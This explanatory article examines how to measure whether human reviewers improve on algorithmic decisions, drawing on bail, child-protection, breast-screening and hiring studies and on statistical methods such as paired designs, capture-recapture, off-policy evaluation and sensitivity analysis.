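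Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same information the tool used. Its decisions, too, would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's. The model is long out of date, so this result has no bearing on what current models could do.

The final report covers the full trial and compares what happened to arrestees, not whether decisions were right. Griffin and colleagues found that making the score available moved bail decisions modestly toward the tool's recommendations. For example, among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all arrestees committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either.

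Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If so, even a judge who made far fewer errors could barely have changed the crime rate, so comparing crime rates is a poor way to measure the accuracy of her decisions.

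The same estimate also raises a problem with how an error is defined. Imai and colleagues divided arrestees into "preventable" cases, who would offend only if released, "risky" cases, who would offend whatever the judge decided, and "safe" cases, who would not offend either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for both preventable and risky cases, although it prevents nothing in a risky case. They acknowledge that a decision's correctness might depend on what would happen under both options, but considering both generally requires stronger assumptions. Where few cases are preventable, many decisions this method counts as correct might do no good.

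The county announced in a December 2019 memo that, without waiting for the results, it would provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report came four years later.

### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a similar experiment in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new report. Over 17 months, Grimon and Mills randomised whether the team had access to the score, assigning households with 4,681 children in total. A household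 that came up again stayed in the same group.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries, into one index. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, though that result alone could be chance (p = 0.068). Teams with the score did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which reports to investigate. The children they did not investigate later came to less harm than those whom teams without the score did not investigate. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

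This is fairly good evidence that the advice helped the social workers, but it doesn't show how much the social workers improved on the algorithm. The law ruled out an arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what might have happened in one. They took the children in the arm without the score, kept the investigation rate at 30%, and assumed that the algorithm would investigate those with the highest scores. They then filled in the outcomes:

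- Where the workers and the algorithm agreed, they used the harm that actually occurred.
- Where the workers investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation.
- Where the algorithm would have investigated and the workers did not, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm that occurred, and tried a range of values for it.

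The second assumption favours the algorithm, so the result is close to a best case for it. For realistic benefits of investigation, children did slightly better when workers decided with the score than in this best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the algorithm probably outperformed the algorithm alone. Their analysis makes that plausible, since the workers did about as well as the algorithm even under an assumption that favoured it. But it's also consistent with the workers adding very little.

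They also asked whether workers should be required to investigate the highest-scoring children. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers did not have the score, and only 0.1 above when they did. So workers with the score were already finding most of the children such a rule would catch, and the rule would probably have added little.

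The trial also differs from ordinary review in that the model produced a score, not a recommendation to investigate, so workers had no provisional decision to override. Grimon and Mills constructed the rule of investigating the top 30% afterwards, and the county could not lawfully have used it. The workers also knew what the caller had just alleged, which was not among the model's inputs. A reviewer who has the same information as the algorithm may have much less to add.

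### Whether to show the advice and whether to keep the reviewer

Randomising the advice estimates how people's decisions with the algorithm's advice differ from their decisions without it. That helps an institution decide whether to give its staff the algorithm. But an institution that already has the algorithm and wants to know how many errors its reviewers prevent needs to compare their decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. The two comparisons can give very different results. In Dane County, showing the judge the score had no measurable effect on her accuracy, but replacing her with the tool would have led to much more needless cash bail.

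Randomising the advice also has limited value for the second question. Most of the information about the judge's overrides comes from cases where she saw the recommendation, and the cases where she didn't only narrow the range. An institution that shows its reviewers every provisional decision could calculate a somewhat wider range without an experiment, as long as its existing records include both those decisions and the later outcomes.

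The experiment is more useful for deciding how review should work. Reviewers who see the algorithm's decision first may defer to it and miss errors they would have noticed on their own. If hiding the decision until they have formed their own view leads to fewer errors, the institution can adopt that order and still have a person check every case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a trial could include a third arm in which the algorithm decides alone. This would replace the range with a direct estimate of what review achieves. But an institution that can lawfully let the algorithm decide alone can also withhold review at random. It needs to hide the advice from some reviewers only if it wants to know whether the advice helps them.

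## The case for deciding every case both ways

An institution that can't lawfully let an algorithm decide alone can still find out what the algorithm would have decided. In a *paired design*, every case goes through both the human procedure and an automatic one running in the background, and researchers compare the two decisions on the same person. Everyone still gets a human review, so the main ethical objection to withholding review at random doesn't arise.

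Where the two decisions differ, the institution can act on the safer one. In cancer screening, that means calling a woman back for tests if either procedure would. Those tests also show which procedure was right. In other fields, neither decision is plainly safer. Jailing a defendant may protect the public but harm the defendant, so a court would have to follow the judge. Nobody would then learn how the other decision would have turned out.

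The design saves a lot of work because only disagreements affect the comparison. If both procedures reach the same yes-or-no decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't change the difference in errors. In the example with 10,000 cases, a panel would need to judge only the 178 overrides to find the 80 prevented errors, the 98 introduced errors and the net of −18. Calculating the capture rate also requires counting the 120 missed errors.

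A study can measure review as the office practises it only if the reviewer sees the algorithm's decision before making her own. Otherwise, the study compares the algorithm with an unaided person.

### The Córdoba trial

Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran a paired trial in the breast screening programme of Córdoba, Spain, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main figures. The trial covered 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for screening between March 2022 and January 2024.

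Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. Under the AI strategy, a program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists a single group of women whose exams all went through both strategies. So two radiologists still read the exams of the 19,917 women whom the AI strategy cleared without a reader.

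| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings (two per exam) | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |

Both strategies found the same 174 cancers, which makes 252 in all. The comparison therefore rests on the 78 cancers that only one strategy found. If the strategies were equally good, each of those 78 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like tosses of a fair coin, and the expected split would be 39 to 39. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from even:

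(54 − 24)² ÷ (54 + 24) = 900 ÷ 78 = 11.5

By chance alone, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 11.5 about 7 times in 10,000, so the AI strategy almost certainly found more cancers.

Pairing made the result this clear. Had the totals of 198 and 228 come from two separate groups of 31,301 women, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, because one group might have contained more women with cancer. For the reviewer who prevents 80 errors and introduces 98, the paired test gives 18² ÷ 178 = 1.8, which is too small to rule out chance. Even a panel that judged all her overrides perfectly could not tell from one year's cases whether she does more harm than good.

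The gain came almost entirely from ordinary mammograms, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers. For tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles, the strategies found about the same number.

Recalls also rose by 14.8% under the AI strategy. The trial's test for "no worse than standard" allowed a relative rise of 5%, so the strategy failed it. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy passed, but these numbers rule that out. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, which implies roughly 1,300 needless recalls under standard reading and 1,500 under the AI strategy.

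### What the readers added in the exams the AI cleared

The 19,917 cleared exams isolate human review, because each had a provisional decision of "normal", which two radiologists then checked. Comparing the whole strategies doesn't isolate it, because radiologists took part in both.

The readers found 11 cancers in 39,834 readings, or about one for every 3,600 readings. That is 0.55 cancers per 1,000 women. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), only one of the two readers had spotted the cancer in 10 of the 11 cases (91%). A single reader would therefore have found six of them on average.

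ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that standard reading missed. This makes the AI strategy look better than it was, because the strategy missed 24 cancers in all. Radiologists read the exams containing the other 13 with the program's help and did not recall the women. The 11 cancers are relevant to whether radiologists should read the cleared exams, but judging the whole strategy requires counting all 24.

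In this group, the readers introduced an error each time they recalled a healthy woman. The trial's overall totals show only that there were at most about 1,300 such errors. If needless recalls had been spread evenly over all exams, about 830 would have been among the cleared ones. The true number is probably lower because the AI cleared the less suspicious images.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives a full count for a similar group. The researchers ran an AI model on 114,229 past mammograms from San Francisco to see what would have happened if it had ruled out the low-risk ones. At one threshold, it would have ruled out 85,220 exams, 223 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had recalled 141 of those women and missed the other 82, a capture rate of 63%. They had also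 recalled 5,803 women without cancer, a spoiling rate of 6.8%, or 41 needless recalls for each cancer found.

Needless recalls in San Francisco were about a sixth less common among the ruled-out exams than among all exams. If the same was true in Córdoba, its readers recalled roughly 700 healthy women in the cleared group, or about 60 for each cancer they found. This is a rough guess, because the two places used different AI systems, and because American radiologists, who usually read alone, recall many more women. Still, the Córdoba readers almost certainly introduced far more errors than they prevented. Whether the reading was worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary return visit.

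### Hiding the algorithm's opinion

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, made sure that readers couldn't defer to the AI in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women screened in the Scottish region of Grampian in 2023. Two people read each mammogram, and a third settled disagreements. None of the three could see the AI's opinion.

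The system showed the AI's opinion only after the ordinary process had ended, and only if the AI would have recalled a woman the readers had not. In those 1,345 cases, two or three senior readers looked again at the images, with the suspicious areas outlined. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Ordinary reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised the total by about 10%.

The senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's warnings, most of them within 30 seconds. In more than half of the dismissed cases, earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area hadn't changed, which the AI could not detect because it didn't analyze earlier images.

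An additional check of this kind can only add to the number of cancers found, so the 11 cancers it found do not show that the AI reads better than people. A third human reader might have found some of them too.

Because the AI's opinion was recorded for every woman, de Vries and colleagues could also work out what 17 different arrangements would have done. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both saw no reason to recall a woman. With a suitable threshold, this arrangement would have found every cancer that ordinary reading found and cut recalls by 12.2%. In the cases where the AI would have replaced the second reader, that reader therefore caught no cancers and caused about 60 needless recalls. The comparison included only 106 cancers, though, so a larger study might well find a few that the second reader catches.

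The results of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, are less favourable to leaving out the second reader. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) report them in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies. One radiologist plus an AI found 4.70 cancers per 1,000 women, and adding a second radiologist raised this to 4.84. That is about 8 more cancers across the study, with roughly 170 more recalls.

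Such calculations assume that people would read the same way if the arrangement were put into practice. de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that lighter workloads might change how readers perform, and that their readers may have taken more care because they knew about the study. The same doubt applies to Córdoba, where standard reading still covered every exam. Radiologists who saw only the riskier third might find more cancers, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, but they might also recall more healthy women. Of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, 11 used past records, which cannot show such changes.

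### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

No test can settle whether a claimant was too ill to work the way a biopsy settles whether a woman has cancer, so an institution has to rely on people to determine the correct answer. The usual method is *independent double review*, in which two reviewers each decide the case from the file. If they agree, their answer is treated as correct. If they disagree, a further judge or panel decides, which is called *adjudication*. Researchers then compare both the algorithm's provisional decision and the office's final decision with that answer.

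Neither reviewer should see the algorithm's decision, the office's final decision or the other reviewer's answer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readings in the records of 1,119,191 women screened in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. Every disagreement went to arbitration, so a second reader who followed the first also kept the case from a further check. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, blinding made almost no difference.

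Screening centres chose for themselves whether to blind the second reader, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres that blinded the second reader, and blinding is unlikely to have caused that difference.

Offices often report how often two reviewers agree, but when most cases are easy this number is high whatever the reviewers do. In the blinded readings that Cooper and colleagues studied, the two readers agreed 96.4% of the time. The first recalled 5.09% of women and the second 4.73%. Two people who picked women at random at those rates would agree 90.7% of the time, nearly always on not recalling. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

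κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.964 − 0.907) ÷ (1 − 0.907) ≈ 0.62

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The same calculation for the unblinded readings gives 0.66. This higher value does not indicate better reading if the second readers were copying the first.

Kappa also doesn't measure how much a disagreement matters. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* describes three studies of CT scans of injured patients in which readings differed in 26% to 37% of cases. In one of them, the second reading changed the care of only 2.3% of patients.

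Adjudicators make mistakes too. Four of the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI had already been through ordinary arbitration, and the arbiter had cleared them. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, found a similar pattern in Norway among cancers that were discovered after a screening had missed them and that an AI would have ranked among the most suspicious 3% of exams. In 60 of these, one of the two original readers had noted a slight suspicion and the other had not. Of those 60 women, 52 were never called back.

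These mistakes distort the result more when they favour one side. Suppose a panel judges the 178 overrides and gets 10% of them wrong at random. It will count about 82 prevented errors and 96 introduced ones, so the net shrinks from −18 to −14. Now suppose the panel tends to trust the algorithm, and wrongly sides with it in 10% of the cases where the reviewer was right. It will count 72 prevented errors and 106 introduced ones, a net of −34, and the reviewer will look almost twice as harmful as she is. Adjudicators should therefore see the two competing answers without knowing where either came from.

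Every procedure being compared should also go through the same adjudication. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs at a hospital in Seoul, compares pairs of human readers with pairs of one human and an AI, and uses the same arbitration structure for both. Any difference in accuracy then comes from replacing a human reader with an AI, not from a stricter or more careful arbiter.

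Finally, the adjudicator should also review some of the cases on which everyone agreed. Two reviewers can make the same mistake, and nobody will find it if the adjudicator sees only disputed cases.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Errors that both the AI and the readers miss can far outnumber the errors that either catches. Hovda and colleagues looked at the 70% of Norwegian exams that their AI scored lowest. Readers had found 107 cancers in them, but another 625 were found within two years. Some of those 625 were probably not yet visible at screening, but a study of disagreements between the AI and the readers would have counted only the 107.

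*Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake, estimates the hidden number from the overlap between two searches. Suppose there are N errors. One reviewer catches n₁ of them, another catches n₂, and m errors are on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and every error is equally easy to spot, the second reviewer should catch the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all errors:

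m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Subtracting the errors that at least one reviewer caught leaves the number that both missed:

(n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ m

Suppose two reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching any one of the 200 wrong provisional decisions among 10,000. Each catches 80, and 32 are on both lists. The formula gives 80 × 80 ÷ 32 = 200, which is the correct total. Together they catch 128, so both miss the other 72.

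Some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose that 100 of the 200 are easy, with a 70% chance of being caught, and 100 are hard, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer still catches 80. But the lists now share only 50 errors, 49 easy and 1 hard, and the estimate falls to 80 × 80 ÷ 50 = 128. The reviewers have caught 110 different errors, so the method gives an estimate of 18 missed errors when there are really 90. It also overestimates each reviewer's capture rate, at 63% instead of 40%.

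The estimate comes out too low whenever both reviewers find the same errors hard. If p is the chance that a reviewer catches a given error, and it is the same for both reviewers but varies from error to error, then on average n₁ and n₂ are each N times the mean of p, while m is N times the mean of p². The formula therefore gives approximately

N × (mean of p)² ÷ (mean of p²)

The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so this is at most N, and it equals N only if every error is equally easy to catch. The estimate can instead be too high if the reviewers have different strengths and so catch few of the same errors. For instance, one may be good with medical evidence and the other with income records.

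A screening trial in Oslo shows how large the bias can be. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023), in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, had four radiologists independently read the exams of 24,301 women, two using ordinary mammograms and two using tomosynthesis as well. One mammogram reader found 146 cancers and the other found 152. Together they found 175, so they had 123 in common. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of 146 × 152 ÷ 123 ≈ 180 cancers, which would mean the two readers together had missed only 5.

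The tomosynthesis readers found 55 cancers that both mammogram readers had missed. Some of these were invisible on the mammograms, so no reader could have caught them there. But when a panel reviewed the mammograms years later, it judged that readers should have caught 27 of the 55. Even counting only those 27, the true number was at least five times the estimate.

The method is also unstable when the overlap is small. In Córdoba, only one of the 11 cancers in the cleared exams was spotted by both readers. The formula gives 36 cancers (6 × 6 ÷ 1) if each reader found five of the other ten, but 11 (11 × 1 ÷ 1) if one reader found all ten. When reviewers share the same training and files, an institution should usually treat the result as a minimum number of errors and the implied capture rate as a maximum.

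### Checking a random sample, as food-benefit offices do

A more dependable way to find shared misses is to take a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody disputed, and investigate each one thoroughly. The United States has long done this for its food-benefit programme, SNAP. States regularly draw random samples of households that receive benefits, and separate samples of households they refused or cut off. State reviewers reinvestigate each sampled case instead of just rereading the file. Federal reviewers then check a random part of the state's sample.

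The federal check corrects the state's figure as well as testing it. In simplified form, the adjusted error is

federal finding in the subsample + b × (state finding in the full sample − state finding in the subsample)

where b measures how closely the federal findings follow the state's. Suppose state reviewers find an average error of $10 per case in 1,000 cases. In the 200 cases that federal reviewers check, the state had found $9 and they find $12. With b = 1, the adjusted error is 12 + (10 − 9) = $13 per case. The state's many cheaper reviews keep the estimate precise, and the smaller number of federal ones correct its bias.

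That second layer matters because states can face penalties for high error rates and so have a reason to find few errors. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and internal committees to explain errors away before reporting them. The department then published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. An agency that measures the value of its own reviewers would face a similar temptation, so it could have outsiders recheck part of its sample.

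SNAP's system measures the errors that remain in final decisions, not the errors that review prevented. An office with an algorithm could adapt it by saving each provisional decision and having the investigator judge both that and the final decision. A plain random sample would waste much of the effort, since 1,000 of the 10,000 cases would contain on average only 8 prevented errors and 10 introduced ones. The office would do better to investigate all 178 overrides and a random 1,000 of the 9,822 decisions that the reviewer let stand.

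The office would find the 80 prevented errors and the 98 introduced ones among the overrides. The other sample would contain about 12 missed errors, which scales up to about 118 for the year, close to the true 120. Allowing for chance, the office could estimate that its reviewer missed between about 60 and 205 errors, which puts her capture rate between 28% and 57%.

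## The case for reanalysing past decisions

Trials and paired studies collect new data, but some researchers think an institution that has used an algorithm with human reviewers for years can often use its existing records instead. Reanalysing them is cheap and doesn't take review away from anyone, and the records cover reviewers' ordinary work. Angelova and colleagues took this approach with court records of bail decisions.

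The general method is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses decisions made under one rule to estimate how an unused rule would have performed. For example, a website can use its records to estimate what it would earn from a new way of choosing advertisements, without trying it on visitors. An institution can use the method to compare reviewing every case with reviewing none, even if it has never followed either rule.

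### Correcting for which cases get reviewed

Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year, of which 1,000 are hard and 9,000 are easy. Reviewers see 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones. An audit later establishes whether each final decision was right. However, the office's software overwrote the provisional decision whenever a reviewer changed it, so nobody can compare decisions before and after review. In an average year, the audit finds:

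| | Cases | Wrong final decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, reviewed | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Hard, not reviewed | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Easy, reviewed | 900 | 7.2 | 0.8% |
| Easy, not reviewed | 8,100 | 81 | 1% |

Reviewed cases had a lower error rate than unreviewed ones, both among hard cases and among easier ones. Overall, though, 3.2% of the reviewed cases ended in a wrong decision, compared with 1.2% of the others. Review looks harmful in these overall figures only because nearly half of the reviewed cases were hard, compared with about 2% of the rest.

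Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out three ways to correct for this. Let R be 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 if not, and let E again be 1 for a wrong final decision and 0 for a right one. Let x stand for everything the file records about the case, which here is only whether it is hard or easy. Two quantities then have to come from the data: e(x), the chance that a case like x gets a review, and m(x), the predicted error rate when a person reviews a case like x. Each of the following averages, taken over all 10,000 cases, estimates the error rate if reviewers saw everything:

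- *Outcome modelling*: the average of m(x)
- *Inverse-probability weighting*: the average of R × E ÷ e(x)
- *Doubly robust*: the average of m(x) + R × (E − m(x)) ÷ e(x)

To evaluate a rule of reviewing nothing, the analyst replaces R with 1 − R and e(x) with 1 − e(x), and uses the unreviewed cases to predict errors.

Outcome modelling applies the error rates of the reviewed cases to all cases. With full review, the office would make 6% × 1,000 + 0.8% × 9,000 = 132 errors. With no review, it would make 10% × 1,000 + 1% × 9,000 = 190. Reviewing everything would therefore prevent 58 errors per 10,000 cases. This figure is net of any errors that reviewers introduce.

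Weighting each reviewed case so that it also represents similar unreviewed cases gives the same answer. A reviewed hard case counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times and a reviewed easy case counts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times, so the total is 48 × 1.25 + 7.2 × 10 = 132 errors.

The doubly robust method starts with the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. Suppose the model is poor and predicts a 3% error rate for every case, or 300 errors in all. The reviewed hard cases contain 24 more errors than predicted, which adds 24 × 1.25 = 30. The reviewed easy cases contain 19.8 fewer, which subtracts 19.8 × 10 = 198. The result is again 132. The method also works if the model is right and the weights are wrong, because the corrections then average zero. It fails when both are wrong. If the analyst also assumed that every case had the same 17% chance of review, the estimate would be 325 errors, which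 is the misleading raw rate of 3.2% applied to all the cases.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets in which the right answer to every item is known. They hid most of this information, estimated the error rate of a decision rule from what was left, and compared the estimate with the truth. The estimates from outcome modelling were often far from the truth. The other two methods were right on average, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. But the researchers had set the probabilities themselves, so they knew them exactly, and an office usually doesn't.

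These methods can also evaluate partial changes. The office's 1,700 reviews already prevent about 34 of the 58 errors. Reviewing the remaining 200 hard cases would prevent 8 more, or one for every 25 reviews. Reviewing the remaining 8,100 easy cases would prevent another 16, or about one for every 500 reviews.

One year of data would not be enough to make these estimates reliable, however. The estimate for full review depends heavily on about seven errors in reviewed easy cases, each of which counts ten times. Allowing for chance, the office could say only that full review would lead to anywhere from 14 more errors to 130 fewer.

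### Two conditions

The first condition is that every kind of case must have some chance of being reviewed and some chance of not being reviewed. If the office reviewed every hard case, it would have no unreviewed hard cases to learn from. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) points out that off-policy evaluation cannot estimate the effect of a decision that never appears in the data. A model will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from easy cases. Many offices fail this condition completely because they send every case above a fixed risk score to a reviewer, although cases just above and below the cutoff can still be informative.

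The second condition is that nothing unrecorded affects both whether a case is reviewed and whether the decision is wrong. This holds if a computer chooses cases for review using only recorded information, but it may not hold if staff choose them. For example, a caseworker might refer a case for review because the claimant sounded confused on the telephone, and that confusion might also make an error more likely.

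Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, argue that the second condition is defensible where an automated system made the past decisions but may rarely hold where people did. In one of their examples, put in medical terms, two equally common kinds of patient look identical in the records. One kind gains 2 points with a drug and nothing without it, while the other gains 1 point without the drug and nothing with it. A doctor who can partly tell them apart gives the drug to 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, for an average gain of 1.2 points. An analyst who has only the records sees that treated patients gained 1.6 on average and concludes that giving everyone the drug would beat the doctor. Treating everyone would actually yield an average of 1.0. The treated patients' average was higher because the doctor had mostly treated patients whom the drug helps.

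### Why overrides are the hardest case

Besides which cases to send to reviewers, an institution may want to know whether their overrides were right. The second condition usually fails for that question. A reviewer who has only the information the algorithm had can still correct its mistakes, but the best reason to override is information missing from the file. If she acts on such information, the cases she overrides differ from those she lets stand in a way the analyst can't see.

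The lender that withheld review at random shows how large the mistake can be. Its reviewer refused 150 applicants whom the algorithm had approved, and the trial showed that about 60 of them would have defaulted. Without the trial, an analyst would have to estimate that number from the 3,850 approved applicants she let through, of whom 140 (3.6%) defaulted. If nothing in the files distinguished the two groups, the analyst would expect only about 5 defaults among the 150 and would conclude that the refusals prevented 5 errors and introduced 145, when they actually prevented about 60 and introduced about 90. The better a reviewer is at spotting bad risks whose files look good, the more this method underestimates the errors she prevents.

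The quality of existing studies is also a concern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

### How much an unrecorded reason could change the answer

No test of the data can show that nothing important went unrecorded. *Sensitivity analysis* instead asks how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to overturn the result. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, use a version called the marginal sensitivity model. It assumes that

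1/Λ ≤ (odds of review, given the file and the hidden reason) ÷ (odds of review, given the file alone) ≤ Λ

where Λ is a number the analyst chooses. If Λ = 1, hidden reasons don't matter. In the example, the odds that a hard case gets a review are 4 to 1. With Λ = 2, the odds for a particular hard case could be anywhere from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1 once the hidden reason is known.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) explains that this amounts to assuming that unobserved outcomes resemble observed ones, up to some reweighting. For errors as rare as these, the unobserved error rate lies between the observed rate divided by Λ and the observed rate multiplied by Λ.

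Take the 1,700 cases that the office did review, which ended with 55 errors. If they had the same error rates as similar unreviewed cases, they would have had 80 + 9 = 89 errors without review. The range widens as Λ rises:

| Λ | Errors without review | Net prevented errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 34 |
| 1.25 | 71 to 111 | 16 to 56 |
| 1.6 | 56 to 142 | 0 to 87 |
| 2 | 45 to 178 | −11 to 123 |

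So the conclusion that review helped holds only if hidden reasons change the odds of review by a factor of less than about 1.6. The office can compare this with the effect of difficulty, which it did record. Without that record, it would put the odds of review at about 1 to 5 for every case. Learning that a case is hard raises the odds to 4 to 1, a factor of about 20. An unrecorded reason with a much weaker effect than difficulty could therefore overturn the conclusion.

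The direction of the bias depends on how cases are chosen for review. If staff mostly send suspicious cases to reviewers, those cases would have had more errors without review than similar unreviewed ones, so review prevented more than 34 errors. If reviewers pick quick cases to meet a target, review prevented fewer.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting new data when it is wide. But a range can also be wide because of how it was calculated. Dorn and Guo show that an earlier, popular method nearly always produces wider ranges than the assumption requires, so an analyst might dismiss a sound result as fragile.

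Sensitivity analysis often gives too little information about overrides to be useful. In the lender's case, an analyst who chose Λ = 2 would allow for at most 11 defaults among the 150 refused applicants. She would need Λ = 11 to include the true figure of 60, and the range would then run from almost none to 60.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies overrides without assuming that the file contains everything a manager knew. It uses records from 15 firms that hire for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could overrule it. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

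The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and vacancies, which gave an average rate of 22%. Managers who overrule the test more often should hire better people if they do so only when they know something useful, but may hire worse people if they also do so out of bias or misplaced confidence.

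Hires were worse when managers made more exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues measured quality mainly by how long people stayed, since the typical worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a one-standard-deviation higher exception rate went with stays about 6% shorter. At the firms that recorded output per hour, the extra exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either.

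The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main weakness is that the records don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant appears to have made an exception. The results held when the researchers used only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

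This is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often. It doesn't show that the firms should have banned exceptions, because the exceptions made by managers who overruled the test less often may have helped. It also doesn't show how many bad hires the managers prevented, because nobody knows how long the applicants who were never hired would have stayed. Comparing stricter and more lenient reviewers can sometimes help estimate such missing outcomes, if cases reach them more or less at random.

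### Testing whether reviewers know something the algorithm doesn't

An institution can also ask whether its reviewers have useful information that the algorithm lacks. If they don't, the case for letting them override it is weaker. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, to predict which of these patients will need hospital care. Admission counted as correct, in hindsight, if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within that time.

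The test has three steps:

1. Match patients into pairs that are identical, or nearly so, on all nine facts.
2. In each pair, swap the doctors' two decisions with a probability of one half, and count the errors that result. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Compare the doctors' real error count with the counts after swapping. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, their real decisions should do no better than the swapped ones.

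The only informative pairs are those in which doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. Among 1,000 identical pairs there were 44 of these, and in 42 the doctors had admitted the right patient. Guessing would get about 22 right, so the doctors almost certainly had information that the score lacked. This may have included blood thinner use, which can make bleeding worse and is not among the nine facts.

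Yet the doctors were less accurate overall than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed very few patients who needed care. People can therefore know something useful and still make more errors than an algorithm, so passing this test does not show that their overrides prevent more errors than they introduce.

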